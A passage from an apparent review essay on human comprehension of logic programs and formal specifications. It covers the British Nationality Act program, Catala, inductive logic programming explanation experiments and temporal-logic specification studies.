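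APES responds with the chain of rules that makes the father relevant. A father is a parent, so if Peter's father was a British citizen on 3 May 1983, Peter has a qualifying parent. Peter was born in the UK after the act took effect, so he would then have acquired citizenship at birth under section 1(1). He is alive, so he would still have it in January 1984 unless he had lost it in between.

The user then names William as the father and answers more questions about him, and APES confirms that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). Typing "how" brings up the last rule used and the four conditions that it needed. Typing "how 2" does the same for condition 2, so the user can go down through the proof a level at a time. In outline, the whole proof is:

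```
Peter is a citizen on 16 Jan 1984
├── he is alive on that date                         user
├── he acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983            section 1(1)
│   ├── he was born in the UK on that date           user
│   ├── that date is after commencement              calculated
│   └── his father William was then a citizen        section 11(1)
│       ├── citizen of the UK and Colonies in 1982   user
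│       └── right of abode in the UK in 1982         user
├── 16 Jan 1984 is after 3 May 1983                  calculated
└── he has not ceased to be a citizen                user
```

Most of the lines marked "user" are plain facts, but William's right of abode is a legal question that depends on the Immigration Act 1971. The user settles it by typing "yes", and anyone reading the proof can see that the conclusion depends on that answer. Sergot and colleagues suggest that a human expert or a formalised version of the 1971 act could supply it.

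One of the questions APES generates about William is whether he was a newborn found abandoned in the UK. The question is pointless because he was born in 1952, and this route is open only to babies found after the act took effect. It comes up because Prolog checks conditions in order, and the rule for abandoned babies lists abandonment before the date. The team had put little effort into ordering the conditions to improve the dialogue.

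### Checking a rule against its section

A lawyer who doubts Peter's result can compare section 1(1) with its rule phrase by phrase. Sergot and colleagues valued the resemblance between the two because it increases confidence that the program is accurate and makes the program easier to maintain. Kowalski (2011), in *How to become a British Citizen*, also notes that the act's English closely resembles the if-then style of logic.

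*Hierarchical formalizations* (Routen and Bench-Capon, 1991) uses a pension rule to show what a program loses when its structure doesn't resemble the statute's. One kind of British pension went to people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, which another section set at 65 for men and 60 for women. In August 1978 an expert might have summarized this as "men over 95 and women over 90". A program based on that summary would be wrong within a year, because eligibility depends on date of birth. A programmer could enter the right dates of birth, but to check them a lawyer would have to combine two sections and do a calculation. If Parliament later changed the pensionable age, nothing in the pension rule would show that it was out of date. When each rule follows its own section, the lawyer can check the sections one at a time.

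Exceptions make it harder to write a rule that is both correct and easy to compare with the statute. Section 79(1) of the Housing Act 1985 defines a secure tenancy by two conditions, one on the landlord and one on the tenant. Section 79(2) makes the definition subject to exceptions in other parts of the act. A rule with only the two conditions is easy to compare with section 79(1), but it gives wrong answers, for example by treating a long tenancy as secure. If the programmer adds every exception to the rule, the answers are right, but the lawyer has to compare one long rule with passages from all over the act. Routen and Bench-Capon see some merit in the compromise of adding a single condition, such as "does not fall under the exceptions in schedule 1", and defining those exceptions separately.

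The Nationality Act program handles exceptions in much the same way. Section 11(1) turned many existing citizens of the UK and Colonies into British citizens, and section 11(2) excluded some of them. The rule for section 11(1) therefore ends with the condition that section 11(2) does not prevent the person from acquiring citizenship. Negation as failure works well here, since it is natural to assume that nobody falls under an exception unless someone can show that they do.

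### The abandoned infant

Section 1(2) deals with newborn babies found abandoned in the UK. Unless "the contrary is shown", the law presumes that such a baby was born in the UK after the act took effect, to a parent who was a citizen or settled there. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
acquires_citizenship(X, Date, sect_1_2) :-
    found_abandoned(X, Date),
    on_or_after_commencement(Date),
    not born_abroad(X),
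    not born_before_commencement(X),
    not parents_unqualified(X).
```

The last condition contains two negatives of different kinds. The `not` is negation as failure, so it means that nobody has shown the parents to be unqualified. The "un" in `parents_unqualified` has to mean something stronger, that the parents really were neither citizens nor settled. Suppose a programmer uses negation as failure for both:

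```
parents_unqualified(X) :- not qualifying_parent(X, _).     % wrong
```

The underscore stands for any date. The line gives the wrong result when both parents are unknown, although it looks harmless in English. It makes a baby's parents unqualified only if the baby has no qualifying parent. But when the parents are unknown, the program cannot prove that either one qualifies, so it treats both as unqualified. The last condition of the main rule then fails, and the baby does not become a citizen, even though Parliament wrote the section to make such babies citizens.

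Sergot and colleagues repaired the definition by requiring the program to identify both parents first:

```
parents_unqualified(X) :-
    father(F, X), unqualified_at_birth(F, X),
    mother(M, X), unqualified_at_birth(M, X).
```

If either parent is unknown, the machine can no longer prove `parents_unqualified`, so the baby becomes a citizen. The team still needed a way to establish that a known parent was neither a citizen nor settled when the baby was born. To define this in full, they would have had to state when each route to citizenship in the act fails. They found that impractical, so they had APES ask the user instead.

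The rule's resemblance to the section does little to help readers catch this kind of mistake. A lawyer could compare the faulty version with section 1(2) and approve it, because every line is true if she reads "not" in the ordinary way. To find the error, she would have to know that "not" here means "the machine cannot prove", or test the program on a baby with unknown parents.

Writing the rule also exposed a gap in the act. If someone later identifies the parents and neither qualified, the program withdraws its conclusion that the child is a citizen. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this case in the act and suspected its drafters had not thought of it.

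### Hypothetical conditions, good character and discretion

Some clauses depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. One covers a person who would have become a citizen "but for his having died". Nobody can say in general what else would have been different if someone had lived longer. The team assumed that the drafters used this wording only to avoid repeating a long list of conditions, so it wrote one set of rules for people who were alive when the act took effect, and another for people who had died before then but met all the other requirements. The team calls this method "extremely tedious". Because these rules spell out everything that the drafters deliberately left unsaid, they resemble their source much less than the rule for section 1(1) does.

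The act also uses vague terms, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", without defining them. The program reaches these terms only after it has replaced every defined term with its definition. The simplest treatment is to assume that the vague condition holds and include it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". The user can then see where judgement is needed. *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, points out that users who supply that judgement themselves may read the terms differently from the courts, which alone can settle their meaning. It adds that the program leaves out later court decisions and other laws that affect how judges read the act.

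Ministerial discretion was easier to represent than the team had expected. Under section 3(4), the Secretary of State may extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances. The team wrote one rule for the normal limit and another for the longer one, which applies only if the Secretary of State allows it. These rules are enough to work out whether a person is a citizen, but they don't help the Secretary of State decide what counts as special circumstances.

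Provisions that restrict the minister's conduct are harder to write as rules. Kowalski later examined section 40, under which the Secretary of State may take away a person's citizenship but must not do so unless satisfied that it is "not conducive to the public good" for the person to keep it. If a programmer wrote this as an ordinary rule, "if the minister has deprived someone of citizenship, then the minister is satisfied about the public good", the program would infer from any deprivation, however arbitrary, that the minister had met the requirement. Kowalski instead adds the requirement as a condition to each rule that permits deprivation. He found no such solution for two parts of section 44. One frees the minister from giving reasons for discretionary decisions, and the other preserves the power of the courts to hear cases about rights under the act. Neither helps to define who is a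 citizen, so neither can become a rule with citizenship as its conclusion.

### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, a legal scholar trained in computer science, was an early supporter of legal expert systems but soon changed his mind. In 1986 he published *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, an attack so fierce that the journal distanced itself from it. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) returns to the dispute and argues that a statute has no agreed core of meaning for a programmer to extract. Lawyers work out what it means by arguing about particular facts in front of a particular judge. He imagines two people in a courtroom, each holding a printout from an expert system in their favor. The barristers he and John Morison interviewed valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the law's content, and one said that success in almost every case depends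 on the judge.

Some of his criticism doesn't apply to the team's work. He quotes, as an example of the method, a rule for section 1(1) that the team offered only as a first approximation and later replaced. He also uses "counterfactual" for any if-then rule, whereas Sergot and colleagues use it for the "would have" clauses, which they list among their difficulties.

They also claimed less than Leith attributes to such projects. They said they aimed to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, and stressed that they had not tackled the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. Routen and Bench-Capon, answering other critics, wrote that they knew of nobody who considered deduction from a formalised statute a complete account of how lawyers reason. Leith had some reason to think the ambitions were larger, since he quotes Kowalski's 1980 statement that predicate logic is the only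 suitable language for representing information.

His point about interpretation still applies to the narrower aim. Somebody has to decide what a rule means before a machine can apply it, and the team did this repeatedly. Section 1(2), for example, doesn't state when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. A close reading suggests the moment of birth, but the program uses the date the baby was found, because the date of birth is usually unknown. A court could disagree with that choice. But barristers mostly see disputed cases, while an office that handles thousands of routine applications needs a consistent reading, and people can at least challenge one that is written down as rules.

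### Logical English

Sergot and colleagues also claim that knowledge in this form "is easy for both naive users and experts to understand". They did not test any readers, so the project provides no evidence that other people can understand the result. In January 1984 they demonstrated the program to government officials who had helped to draft the act, and the officials commented on its possible use in drafting. The project is good evidence that a student can formalise most of a statute in a summer, and it shows which kinds of clause are hard to formalise.

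Logical English, Kowalski's later project, is partly inspired by the way lawyers write and is meant for readers without any training. *Logical English* (2022) calls this the language's ultimate goal, and *Logical English for Law* (2023) presents it as achieved. The 2023 paper gives examples from Italian citizenship law and the US tax code, and reports that translating legal texts helped to find ambiguities and compare the consequences of different readings. This helps the translators, but these examples, like the earlier ones, do not test whether an untrained reader would interpret a rule correctly. The faulty rule about abandoned babies would read just as smoothly in Logical English, and "it is not the case that" would still mean "the machine cannot prove that".

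### Catala

Catala is a programming language for tax and benefit law. In the method that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) describe in *Catala*, a lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together, paragraph by paragraph, and put the code for each paragraph directly beneath its text. The lawyer checks that the two agree, but is not expected to write code or to read it unaided. In French government agencies, by contrast, lawyers usually write a long description in prose and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. The Catala team learned from interviews at one agency that programmers then spent hours on the phone with the lawyers to clear up ambiguities.

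Catala also handles exceptions in a way that avoids the problem with the Housing Act. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts up to $250,000 of a person's gain from selling their home. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another removes the benefit for anyone who has used it in the past two years. A Prolog programmer would normally go back and add `not` conditions to the general rule, whereas a Catala programmer leaves that rule alone and writes each exception under its own paragraph of the statute, with a label linking it to the rule it overrides. The program then uses an exception if one applies and the general rule otherwise. This idea comes from default logic, a formal theory of rules with exceptions. The rest of Catala is closer to a conventional programming language than to Prolog, so results with Catala are only indirect evidence about logic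 programs.

The team's largest example in 2021 was the French system of family benefits, defined in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various government orders. Their version has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They compared its results with those of the official online simulator and found no differences. When they read the simulator's source code, however, they found a mistake that the test cases had missed. The simulator applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, whom the law exempts. Its maintainers corrected the error. This is direct evidence that comparing code closely with the law can find mistakes that testing misses, at least when the people doing it know both well.

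The work is also slow. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of section 121, although a lawyer working with the team considered it one of the hardest sections in the US tax code. Merigoux and colleagues estimate that a small team could formalise the whole tax code in a few years.

Later work has moved closer to real administration. Merigoux (2023), in *Experience report*, describes an attempt to reproduce the government program that calculates French housing benefits, whereas most earlier projects had formalised laws that no agency had yet automated. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports that the project has completed proofs of concept with the family benefits agency and the tax administration, but does not report that either agency has replaced its existing system.

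Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers can read the code. The participants were 18 law students in Paris who had never programmed. They heard a half-hour talk about the project and a 15-minute explanation of section 121, then had ten minutes to read the code for its first paragraph and fill in a questionnaire. They filled it in again after a 15-minute question-and-answer session with the researchers. More of them answered positively the second time, for example on whether they could understand the code and connect it to the law.

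The last question was whether the students could certify that the code followed the law exactly. It didn't, because the researchers had replaced "at most" with "at least". After the discussion, seven students answered yes, and only two of them had spotted the mistake. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but all seven should have answered no, including the two who had noticed the error. The researchers concede that the study lacked scientific rigour and attribute the many negative answers to the French students' unfamiliarity with US tax law. They also had no comparison group reading the same rules in Prolog, Python or plain English, so the result cannot show whether Catala made the error easier to find.

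## Experiments on people using learned logic programs

Researchers in inductive logic programming (ILP) have run better-controlled experiments than the Catala trial. In ILP, a machine searches for a logic program that fits given examples and background knowledge. Participants in the experiments studied machine-learned rules, or explanations based on such rules, and then answered questions that had right and wrong answers.

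### Michie's scale and the explanation effect

In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed three standards for learning systems. A system meets the weak standard if its predictions improve as it receives more data. The strong standard also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols, such as the rules of a logic program. The ultra-strong standard also requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than if they had only studied the same data.

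ILP systems meet the strong standard by design, because they output logic programs. Whether a system is ultra-strong depends on how people perform. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of AI systems for scientific research, observes that the ultra-strong standard makes explanation an empirical question.

For thirty years nobody tried to test whether people could understand learned logic programs. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, attribute this to the lack of a way to measure understanding, and they adapt one from the reading tests given to schoolchildren. They define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy of people who study it briefly and then use it to classify new cases.

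Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned Michie's comparison into a number:

$$E = \bar{s}_{\text{explained}} - \bar{s}_{\text{examples}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{explained}}$ is the mean score of people who studied the machine's explanation, and $\bar{s}_{\text{examples}}$ is the mean score of people who studied only examples. If the first group averages 70% and the second 55%, the effect is 15 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanation did harm. A statistical test has to show that a difference in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance.

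The measure compares an explanation with no explanation, so a positive effect doesn't show that a logic program is easier to understand than a paragraph of English or a few lines of Python with the same content.

### Family trees without the names

Muggleton and colleagues first tested what makes a program easy or hard to read. They gave four small programs about a family tree to 78 cognitive science students in Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course on Prolog. Each program defined a predicate called only `p`. With its variables renamed, one version of the program for great-grandparents was:

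```
p(A,D)  :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C), p1(C,D).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

The helper predicate `p1` means "is a parent of". Without it, the program needs eight rules, one for each combination of fathers and mothers over three generations. Every student saw two programs with the helper and two without. Some students saw the words `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`, and two-letter codes instead of people's names.

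The students answered seven questions on each program, such as whether `p(john,sam)` was true, and tried to give `p` a meaningful name. The last column below is calculated from the published group means and includes the few students who did not name `p`.

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score (out of 7) | Mean score of those who named it wrongly | Mean score of all 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
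| grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 5.7 |
| grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 5.9 |
| great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.2 |
| ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 4.2 |

Students who saw ordinary words scored higher on all four programs. The difference was statistically significant only for the grandfather program (p = .03), and it narrowly missed significance for great-grandparents (p = .069). Meaningless names probably make programs harder to understand, but this experiment is only modest evidence for that. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, some worked around the problem by writing their own names for `p` and `p1` on the question paper before answering, though nobody had told them to.

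Students who named a program correctly also answered more questions correctly. The researchers asked some students to name the program before the questions and others afterwards, and naming it first gave no general advantage. A correct name may therefore be a sign that the student already understood the program, rather than something that helped them understand it.

The evidence on complexity is also mixed. Adding the helper predicate did not raise scores in general. Its benefit came close to significance (p = .09) only in the hardest condition, when students read the great-grandparent program with coded names and had not yet tried to name it. Students did best on the great-grandparent program, even though it has the longest version of any of the four programs, and worst on the ancestor program, which has four rules in either version.

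The ancestor program is recursive. One of its rules uses the predicate it defines, so a reader has to apply the same rule repeatedly. This may be harder than reading eight similar rules that each apply once. But every student saw the ancestor program last, and Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or boredom could explain the low scores.

### A rule that students could apply but not find

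The second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong standard directly. The researchers disguised the grandparent program as chemistry and gave it to 43 other Osnabrück students who knew Prolog. The students saw 21 observations about two made-up reactions, `q1` and `q2`, and ten test results that stated whether a pair of substances was linked by an exothermic reaction, one that releases energy. An ILP system called Metagol had found four rules. With their variables renamed, they are:

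```
exothermic(A,C) :- q1(A,B), q1(B,C).
exothermic(A,C) :- q1(A,B), q2(B,C).
exothermic(A,C) :- q2(A,B), q2(B,C).
exothermic(A,C) :- q2(A,B), q1(B,C).
```

Together, the four rules mean that any two reactions in a row count as exothermic. One group of 22 students first tried to work this out from the data. Thirteen wrote down a rule, and only one got it right. The others were often too narrow or too broad. One student, for instance, wrote only the last of the four.

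The researchers left out the student who had succeeded. The remaining 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. They could have expected to score higher by tossing a coin on the true-or-false questions alone, so many of them presumably chose "don't know". After they saw Metagol's rules, their average rose to 5.24 (p < .001). The other 21 students, who saw the rules without trying to find them first, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different.

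The comparison that best fits the formula is between the students who had seen only examples and the separate group who went straight to the rules. It gives

$$E = 4.33 - 1.76 = 2.57,$$

or about 37 percentage points. If we put the excluded student back, with his or her perfect score, the effect falls only slightly, to about 33 points.

Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, and the effect is too large to dismiss. It shows that a machine can find a rule that most people miss, and that people with some training can then use it, though not that they can use it reliably. A Prolog system would have answered every question correctly, but the students, with only four short rules to apply, failed on between a quarter and two-fifths of them.

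### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Ai and colleagues next tested whether learned rules could teach people to play a game. They began with noughts and crosses. Their ILP system, MIPlain, learned when the first player can force a win in one, two or three of her own moves. With descriptive names for its variables, the two-move rule is:

```
win_2(Before, After) :- move(Before, After), win_2_1(After).
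win_2_1(Board) :- number_of_pairs(Board, x, 2),
                  number_of_pairs(Board, o, 0).
```

A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Under the rule, the player makes a move that gives her two pairs and leaves her opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player completes the other.

Three trials, with undergraduates, German schoolchildren and people recruited online, found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the researchers thought that the explanations had overwhelmed the children. They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players win by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but players are less likely to notice the resemblance.

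The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose scores before training were near the average. They all answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions and then answered 15 more. During training, everyone learned which moves were right. Half also saw pictures and short texts that explained why, for example that a move created two pairs and left the opponent with none.

For wins in two moves, people who had seen the explanations did better than those who had not (p = .028). For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference. For wins in three moves, the two groups started at the same level, but the explanations, which were correct and based on a correct rule, lowered the performance of the people who received them (p = .005).

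Ai and colleagues account for these results with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation does harm if the rule is too long for people to learn as a whole, because they then act on fragments of it. It does not help if applying the rule takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it.

They estimate length by counting how many different programs a learner might have to consider. With $m$ templates for rules, $p$ predicates and at most $j$ conditions in each rule, the number of possible programs with $n$ rules is at most

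$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}.$$

For the Island Game, they use $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. Two rules allow 1,024 programs and four allow about a million. The three-move strategy takes seven rules, which allow about 34 billion.

To estimate mental effort, they add up the symbols a person would have to keep in mind. A board of nine squares scores 10, one for each square and one for the board itself. Finding one legal move scores 34, because the person has to think of the positions before and after the move. By this count, using the rule for winning in one move takes no less effort than looking for the winning move directly, which is consistent with the rule's lack of benefit.

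The theory fits the results, but the test was not very demanding. The researchers used what participants in the same experiment wrote about their strategies to estimate the longest program that people could learn. They set the limit at two rules for people recruited online and four for students. Only the three-move strategy exceeded these limits, and it was also for the hardest positions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation's length from that of the task's difficulty.

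The written descriptions also show that people may learn little of a rule. For wins in two moves, the people recruited online described the strategy well in only 2 of 37 answers if they had seen explanations, and in 1 of 33 if they had not. Nobody described the strategy well for wins in three moves.

### Teaching one idea before another

If long rules overwhelm people, a teacher can break them up and start with the simpler parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging short sorted lists into longer ones. An ILP system can learn to sort with three further rules if it already has a program for merging, but needs five if it doesn't.

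The researchers expected the same advantage for people. Participants arranged fruits by weight, using an on-screen balance scale because the weights were hidden. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. In each case, half received texts and pictures that explained merging and were based on the learned program. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average, which left about 20 in each of the four groups.

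People who learned merging first sorted better in the final test (p = .001). Part of this advantage may come from recent practice, which Ai and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the scores. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who had learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had practised merging after sorting.

The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting. The researchers had predicted this for merging, because the learned rule was no easier to apply than an ordinary solution, and they counted the result as support for the cognitive window. The support is weak, because a modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

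The researchers do report that explanations changed how people sorted. Among those who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number who used a method resembling quicksort, an efficient sorting algorithm, rose from 7 of 20 in practice to 13 of 20 in the test (p = .031). Answers that used this method also scored higher than the rest. But the researchers counted anyone who used a method at least once, and people had twice as many chances to do so in the test, which had eight questions to the practice's four. The share of all answers that used the quicksort-like method rose only from 17.5% to 23.8%. People also changed methods in groups that saw no explanations. For example, in the group that learned merging first without explanations, the number who used merge sort rose from 2 of 20 to 9 of 20.

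### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting experiments, researchers had to design templates by hand to turn the learned rules into text, which takes expert work for every new topic. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work instead.

The task was to find one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good first test divides the possible faults into two groups of similar size, so that either result eliminates about half of them. If a fraction $q$ of the possible faults falls into the smaller group, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

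$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information. A test that separates one fault from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each answer by this measure, adjusted so that the best available test always got 1.

An ILP system learned programs that choose the best test. Two language models trained on code then described the programs in plain English, and a third model combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three models rated the results. Human experts checked the top quarter for errors and chose one explanation for each of three lessons: finding the parts of a circuit that power only one bulb, dividing the gates into two groups, and choosing the most balanced test.

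The judges rated the explanations made this way above those that a single model wrote from programs that lacked meaningful names. In a separate comparison on the Island Game and sorting tasks, they also preferred these explanations to the hand-made templates from the earlier experiments, saying the templates gave too little context and depth.

The researchers then recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took unusually long. Of the remaining 144 people, 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also received the model-written explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone answered 15 test questions, five each on circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list, which all call for the same strategy.

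| Domain | p-value for any difference among the three groups |
|---|---|
| Electrical circuits | .32 |
| Water pipes | .85 |
| Ordered lists | .41 |

None of these differences is significant, so the model-written explanations gave no detectable advantage over practice alone, on circuits or on the two related tasks. The researchers had registered the analysis in advance, so they could not have chosen it to suit the results. A small benefit might not show up in groups of this size, but the judges' high ratings did not predict what people learned.

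The lesson on choosing a test shows the difference in style. The experts advised people to pick the test that makes the smaller of the two groups as large as possible. The language model gave the same advice, but first introduced a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and then described a five-step procedure for using them. Ai and colleagues suggest that the added complexity required more effort from readers than it saved, as the cognitive window would predict.

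The model-written explanations may also have been inaccurate. In the lesson on dividing a circuit, the experts grouped the gates whose outgoing cables all eventually lead to the test point. The model-written version instead grouped the gates that receive power only from the test point, which lie on the other side of it. Both descriptions split a simple chain of gates at the same place, but they split a circuit differently if it has a bypass around the test point. The researchers chose the model-written version because they thought it described the learned strategy correctly. A logic program fixes the direction of such a relation by the order of its arguments, but a reader who sees only the prose cannot tell that the translation has reversed it.

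The judges also made mistakes, giving scores of 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to another explanation, which the researchers had rejected because its method fails in many circuits. All the models in this study date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may explain and judge much better. Testing this would require repeating the trial with people.

The short expert-written explanations seemed to help some participants. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those with expert explanations did better on circuits than both other groups (p = .046 against practice alone and p = .038 against the model-written explanations). This finding is exploratory, since the researchers looked for it after the planned analysis had found nothing. Participants also answered the test questions after the lessons, so the explanations may have influenced who did well on the first question.

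The pattern on the other tasks is less convincing. For ordered lists, the advantage appeared among people who started well and read the explanations slowly. For water pipes, it appeared on difficult questions among people who started well and read the explanations quickly. With so many ways to divide 144 people, some apparent benefits are likely to arise by chance. A new trial with the comparison fixed in advance could settle whether short explanations help people who start well.

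### From short rules to readable programs

Only the two Osnabrück experiments give direct evidence on whether people can understand logic programs, because in the others people saw text and pictures instead of programs. In the Island Game, the researchers had adjusted the translation by hand, so the benefits and harms found there may come from the wording or the pictures as much as from the rule.

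The Osnabrück readers also had easier programs than most people who inspect logic programs at work. No program had more than eight rules, whereas the one for the British Nationality Act needed about 500. The programs also didn't use negation as failure, the feature that made the faulty rule about abandoned babies hard to spot. All the readers had studied Prolog, so their scores are weak evidence of how well lawyers, clerks or applicants who haven't studied it would understand such programs.

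People had also chosen most of the names in the programs. The Island Game program is readable largely because the researchers supplied the predicate `number_of_pairs`, which captures what a good player looks for. The helper predicates that the machine invented have names such as `win_2_1`, and a person has to work out what they mean. That is manageable for one or two helpers, but a large learned program could have hundreds.

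Good structure plausibly makes larger programs easier to understand, but there is little evidence for this. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) favours this view but says that no psychological research was known to support it. It also says that no learning system of the time could produce deeply structured logical theories for realistic problems, so researchers had no suitable learned theories to test on readers. They could still use large programs written by hand.

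In these experiments, people mostly had to apply a rule to a new case. This is close to following a single derivation, and the trained students could do it fairly well. They did not have to judge whether a rule was correct, as a lawyer must when comparing a program with a statute. Researchers have tested that ability more directly with formal specifications.

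## Experiments on people checking formal specifications

A formal specification states in logic what a system must or must not do. Engineers write specifications to check software, and roboticists write them to limit how a robot may move. A machine can test whether a system obeys its specification, but a person has to judge whether the specification is right. Most experiments on how well people do this use temporal logic, which describes how things change over time.

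Two of its operators are `always` and `eventually`. A rule for a lift door might be:

```
always(door_open -> eventually(door_closed))
```

The formula means "at every moment, if the door is open, it will be closed at some later moment." A trace, which is a sequence of states, satisfies the formula if the door closes after every opening, and violates it otherwise. Without `always`, the formula covers only the first moment, so a door that starts closed could later open and stay open forever without violating it.

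Temporal logic is a hard reasoning language, because its definitions settle whether a trace satisfies a formula. But results for temporal logic only partly carry over to logic programs, because the permit program yields one set of conclusions from its facts, whereas a temporal formula allows every trace it does not rule out. The lift formula, for instance, allows the door to stay open for a week.

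### Capture the flag

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 adults on signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic whose operators carry time limits. The participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each question showed a starting position and a specification for blue's movements. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether it permitted a plan that loses.

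An invented example, simpler than the real ones, shows what this involves:

```
always(not near_red) and eventually(at_flag) and eventually(at_home)
```

It is natural to picture blue fetching the flag and bringing it home, and that plan does satisfy the formula. But blue starts at home, so the last condition holds from the first moment. A plan in which blue walks to the flag and stays there also satisfies the formula, and it loses. To rule it out, the author has to put one `eventually` inside the other:

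```
always(not near_red) and eventually(at_flag and eventually(at_home))
```

Most participants were volunteers from the general public. The researchers also invited members of research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Everyone received a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, then answered 30 questions and earned money for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33% on average, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

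Participants saw specifications as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees. Their accuracy did not differ significantly among the three formats, although they tended to prefer the English. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't fully explain their mistakes, since the English version spelled out every symbol. Logical English also relies on English wording, so it may not make people more accurate either. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference, but none was very long (17 to 49 symbols).

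More often than not, people accepted the specifications they were shown, even when those specifications allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For anyone approving a robot's instructions, wrongly accepting a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the failures go undiscovered.

People were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be a useful warning of mistakes (an effect size of 0.09 standard deviations). The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28).

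Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with words such as "interpretable", and found 25 that claimed people could understand specifications written in it. Only three cited any social science in support, and none of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

### Asking people to show their work

In a follow-up, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. They recruited 55 adults, again mostly from the general public. In their game, blue wins by reaching a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. Each person judged ten specifications, which were longer than those in the first study.

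One group just gave their answers. Before answering, the other two had to draw paths on the grid that satisfied the specification, either three winning paths for "valid" or one losing path for "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked each path against the specification and rejected any that broke it.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
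| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths and got feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because people now chose between two answers and could expect to get 50% by guessing. All three groups did better than chance, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The figures exclude eight people who gave up. With about 15 people left in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of ten points. It also lasted only one session, whereas much of the evidence for active learning comes from courses that run for a semester or more.

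The paths people drew help to explain why drawing them helped so little. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification. But people who drew correct paths also made mistakes. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were accompanied by correct paths more often than right answers were. This makes sense because most bad specifications permit some good behaviour, so someone can draw three winning paths without finding the one losing path that would prove the specification invalid. One participant took a better approach, imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it.

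Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy in this study, so the tendency to accept specifications seen in the first study did not clearly reappear. That tendency may depend partly on the questions or on the choice of answers.

### What people misread in temporal logic

The capture-the-flag studies measured how often people were wrong, while *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examined which mistakes people make. The project began after two of the researchers attended a robot planning talk where the speaker made an error while introducing linear temporal logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed the error.

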